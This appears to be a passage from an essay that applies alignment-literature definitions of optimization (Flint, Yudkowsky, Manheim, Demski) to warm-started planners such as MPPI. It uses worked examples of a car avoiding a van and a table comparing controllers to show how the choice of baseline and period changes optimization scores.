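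Internal search helps a system adapt to a new situation only if its candidates include something suitable for that situation. In Trevisan and Alonso-Mora's test with the thrown box, ordinary MPPI was searching at every step and still hit the box. Warm-started planners are therefore a reason for caution about an argument made by a researcher who co-wrote the paper on learned optimizers that prompted Demski's essay. The researcher gave adaptability as a reason for concentrating on selection, arguing that in a very different situation a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. The researcher had "fairly low confidence" in this argument.

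In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint instead defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. This definition doesn't separate the optimizer from the thing it optimizes.

This suits a warm-started planner because it treats the machine and the carried plan as one system. In the two-step example at a variance of 0.1, the deviation and the carried action both shrink toward zero from any starting values, so the pair is an optimizing system. At 0.01, both grow, so the pair is not an optimizing system, even though only the variance in the code has changed.

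Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the program's current estimate, the next steps correct the error and the final output is unchanged. Overwriting a planner's carried plan likewise has no effect on a fresh-start planner, or on a fixed-reference planner with unlimited samples. With a moving reference, the resulting error fades over several updates.

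However, a car acts on its estimate before the correction is complete. Suppose someone adds 8 degrees to every steering angle in a long carried plan, and each update halves the error. If nothing else changes, the car's next steering angles are wrong by 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. By the time the plan recovers, these errors have put the car somewhere else on the road, and it can only compensate for them.

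The square-root program's objective, (x² − 2)², has a second minimum at −√2, which Flint doesn't mention. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program will converge to the wrong root. Overwriting a left-hand plan with a right-hand one could have a similar effect on the car. Flint's definition covers systems with several targets, such as a ball in a valley with more than one low point, so a planner that settles on either side of the van would still count as an optimizing system, whether or not that side was the better one.

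Flint also asks how clearly a system divides into an engine and an object of optimization. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object, but a growing tree has no such division. A fresh-start planner divides almost as clearly as the robot and vase. With a moving reference, the division is less clear because the updates improve the carried plan, which is also part of the mechanism that decides what the machine does next.

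### Optimization measured step by step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed measuring optimization by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, with a smaller fraction meaning more optimization. *mathematical measures of optimization power* gives the measure in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that fraction. If one in a thousand possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is about ten bits.

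For a warm-started planner, the score depends heavily on what counts as a random choice. Take the earlier planner that centres each round on the best of the previous 1,000 samples, and that gets about 9.7 standard deviations from the base proposal in three rounds. There are at least three ways to score this:

- Counting draws gives about 12 bits, because the planner has looked at 3,000 candidates.
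- Scoring each round against its own proposal gives about 10.7 bits per round, or 32 in total.
- Scoring the final plan against the base proposal gives about 73 bits.

Measuring optimization per step gives the second figure and captures less than half of the third. Adding up the KL divergence of separate steps understated the plan's total drift in the same way.

David Manheim (2019), in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, argues that the number of points examined is a poor measure for gradient descent, which concentrates on one part of the space and ignores the rest. Gradient descent is usually far more efficient than random search, so it can reach a result that would take random search an enormous number of points to find. Demski replied in a comment that Yudkowsky's definition still basically makes sense, but the picture of optimization as random search behind it doesn't. The three figures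 fit this reply. The planner's 73 bits mean that a random draw would match its plan about once in 10²² attempts, but the planner found that plan by following a slope, not by comparing 10²² plans.

Manheim also worries that a narrowly focused search can examine one region in great detail and miss a far better one elsewhere, and doesn't see how to measure this. Scoring plans against a fixed baseline does measure it in principle. Suppose 2.3% of the plans drawn from the base proposal clear the van on the right, and all of these are better than any left-hand plan. A planner that only finds left-hand plans can never score more than 5.5 bits, however much it refines them. The same planner could seem to improve at every step if it were scored against its own latest proposal.

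These scores apply to plans inside the model. Demski notes that choosing a baseline is much more subjective for the machine itself, because it follows only one path and it is unclear what an "un-optimized" path would have been. The two-step example illustrates this choice. The machine starts at a distance of 1 from its target, and the table gives its distance after ten steps.

| | Variance 0.01 | Variance 0.1 |
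|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Fresh start from zero | 4.3 | 0.42 |
| Carried plan | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Exact regulator | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Compared with no control, the planner with the carried plan seems useful even at a variance of 0.01, since it ends at 3.6 instead of 6.2. But it fails Flint's test, because the machine ends further from the target than it started. Only the comparison with a fresh start isolates the carried plan's contribution. Carrying the plan improves the result from 4.3 to 3.6 in the first case and from 0.42 to 0.11 in the second.

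A single standard measure would avoid these choices, but there may not be one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses whether optimization could have a universal scale, like the one Claude Shannon's theory of communication gave information. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, presents evidence against that approach. For now, a figure for how much a planner optimizes means little without a baseline and a period.

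The baseline should probably depend on the question. The base proposal is the natural baseline for measuring how unusual the machine's behavior has become, while a fresh-start planner with the same number of rollouts is better for measuring what the warm start adds. The carried plan is useful mainly for checking that a single update isn't too large.

The period should be at least as long as the planner's memory, which can last from a few updates to dozens. Feedback through the machine can lengthen or shorten the memory. In the two-step example at a variance of 0.1, a deviation takes about 20 steps to fall to 1% of its size, compared with six under the exact regulator. A choice of which side to pass on can last even longer, because small updates may never reverse it. A test of the car and the van therefore has to run at least until the car has passed the van or hit it.
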